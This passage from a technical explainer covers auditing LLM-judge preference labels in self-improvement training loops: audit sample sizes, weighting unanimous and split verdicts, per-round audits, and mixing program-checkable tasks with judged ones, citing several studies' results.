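or about 71% to 79%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 400 labels are as informative about a million pairs as about 20,000. Halving the margin takes 1,600 labels. At a dollar or more per label, the smaller audit costs at least $400.

The sample should include pairs on which all the judges agreed, because judges can be unanimously wrong. Suppose a panel was unanimous on 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, and people would agree with 85% of those labels and 60% of the other 4,000. People would then agree with 75% of the labels overall. Auditing only the split verdicts would give an estimate of 60% and miss 900 wrong labels among the unanimous pairs. A random sample of 400 pairs would contain about 240 unanimous ones, enough to estimate their agreement rate to within about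 5 points.

A developer might want to sample more split pairs, since correcting those is more productive. That works if the final estimate weights each group by its share of the dataset. With 200 labels from each group, the estimate would be 0.6 times the agreement on unanimous pairs plus 0.4 times the agreement on split pairs, which gives 75%. A plain average would give 72.5%.

The 75% measures agreement with people, who disagree with one another and make mistakes. If a second person labels some of the same pairs, the results show how much of the other 25% is ordinary disagreement. They don't reveal shared misconceptions. For example, a reader who also thinks that winter comes from the Earth's distance from the Sun would approve C. For factual instructions, the auditors need expertise or a source to check the answers against.

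Each round needs its own audit, because both the judge and the candidates change. With 400 new pairs per round, a change in agreement smaller than about 6 percentage points could plausibly be chance. With 1,600 pairs, the threshold is about 3 points. Comparing only consecutive rounds could therefore miss a slow decline, so the developer should also compare each round with the first.

### Mixing checked and judged tasks

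Many pipelines need both tasks that programs can check, such as arithmetic, and tasks that they can't, such as getting the tone right. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that self-generated supervision improves a model, but that the gains level off below what true labels achieve. In the 15-round study, Wang and colleagues added outside mathematics data after the loop stalled, which raised the student's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6% to 55.7%. The most useful additions resembled questions that the student was getting wrong.

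Improvement on one kind of task, checked or judged, doesn't reliably carry over to the other. Training on judged tasks lowered the GSM8K score in Yuan and colleagues' experiment but raised it from 53% to 55% in the four-round experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. In Lin's experiments, better results on the training problems didn't transfer to harder or non-English ones. These results suggest keeping both kinds of task in every round and reporting their scores separately, so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in the other. None of the studies varied the proportion of checked to judged tasks, so they don't support a particular mix.

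Checkable tasks can also test the judge. A developer can mix a few hundred pairs with known answers into each round's comparisons and track how often the judge picks the correct response. If accuracy falls, the developer has reason to stop the loop before training on that round's verdicts. The test needs no new human labels. But a judge can stay accurate on arithmetic while getting worse at assessing explanations of winter, so the developer still needs the human audit for the judged tasks.
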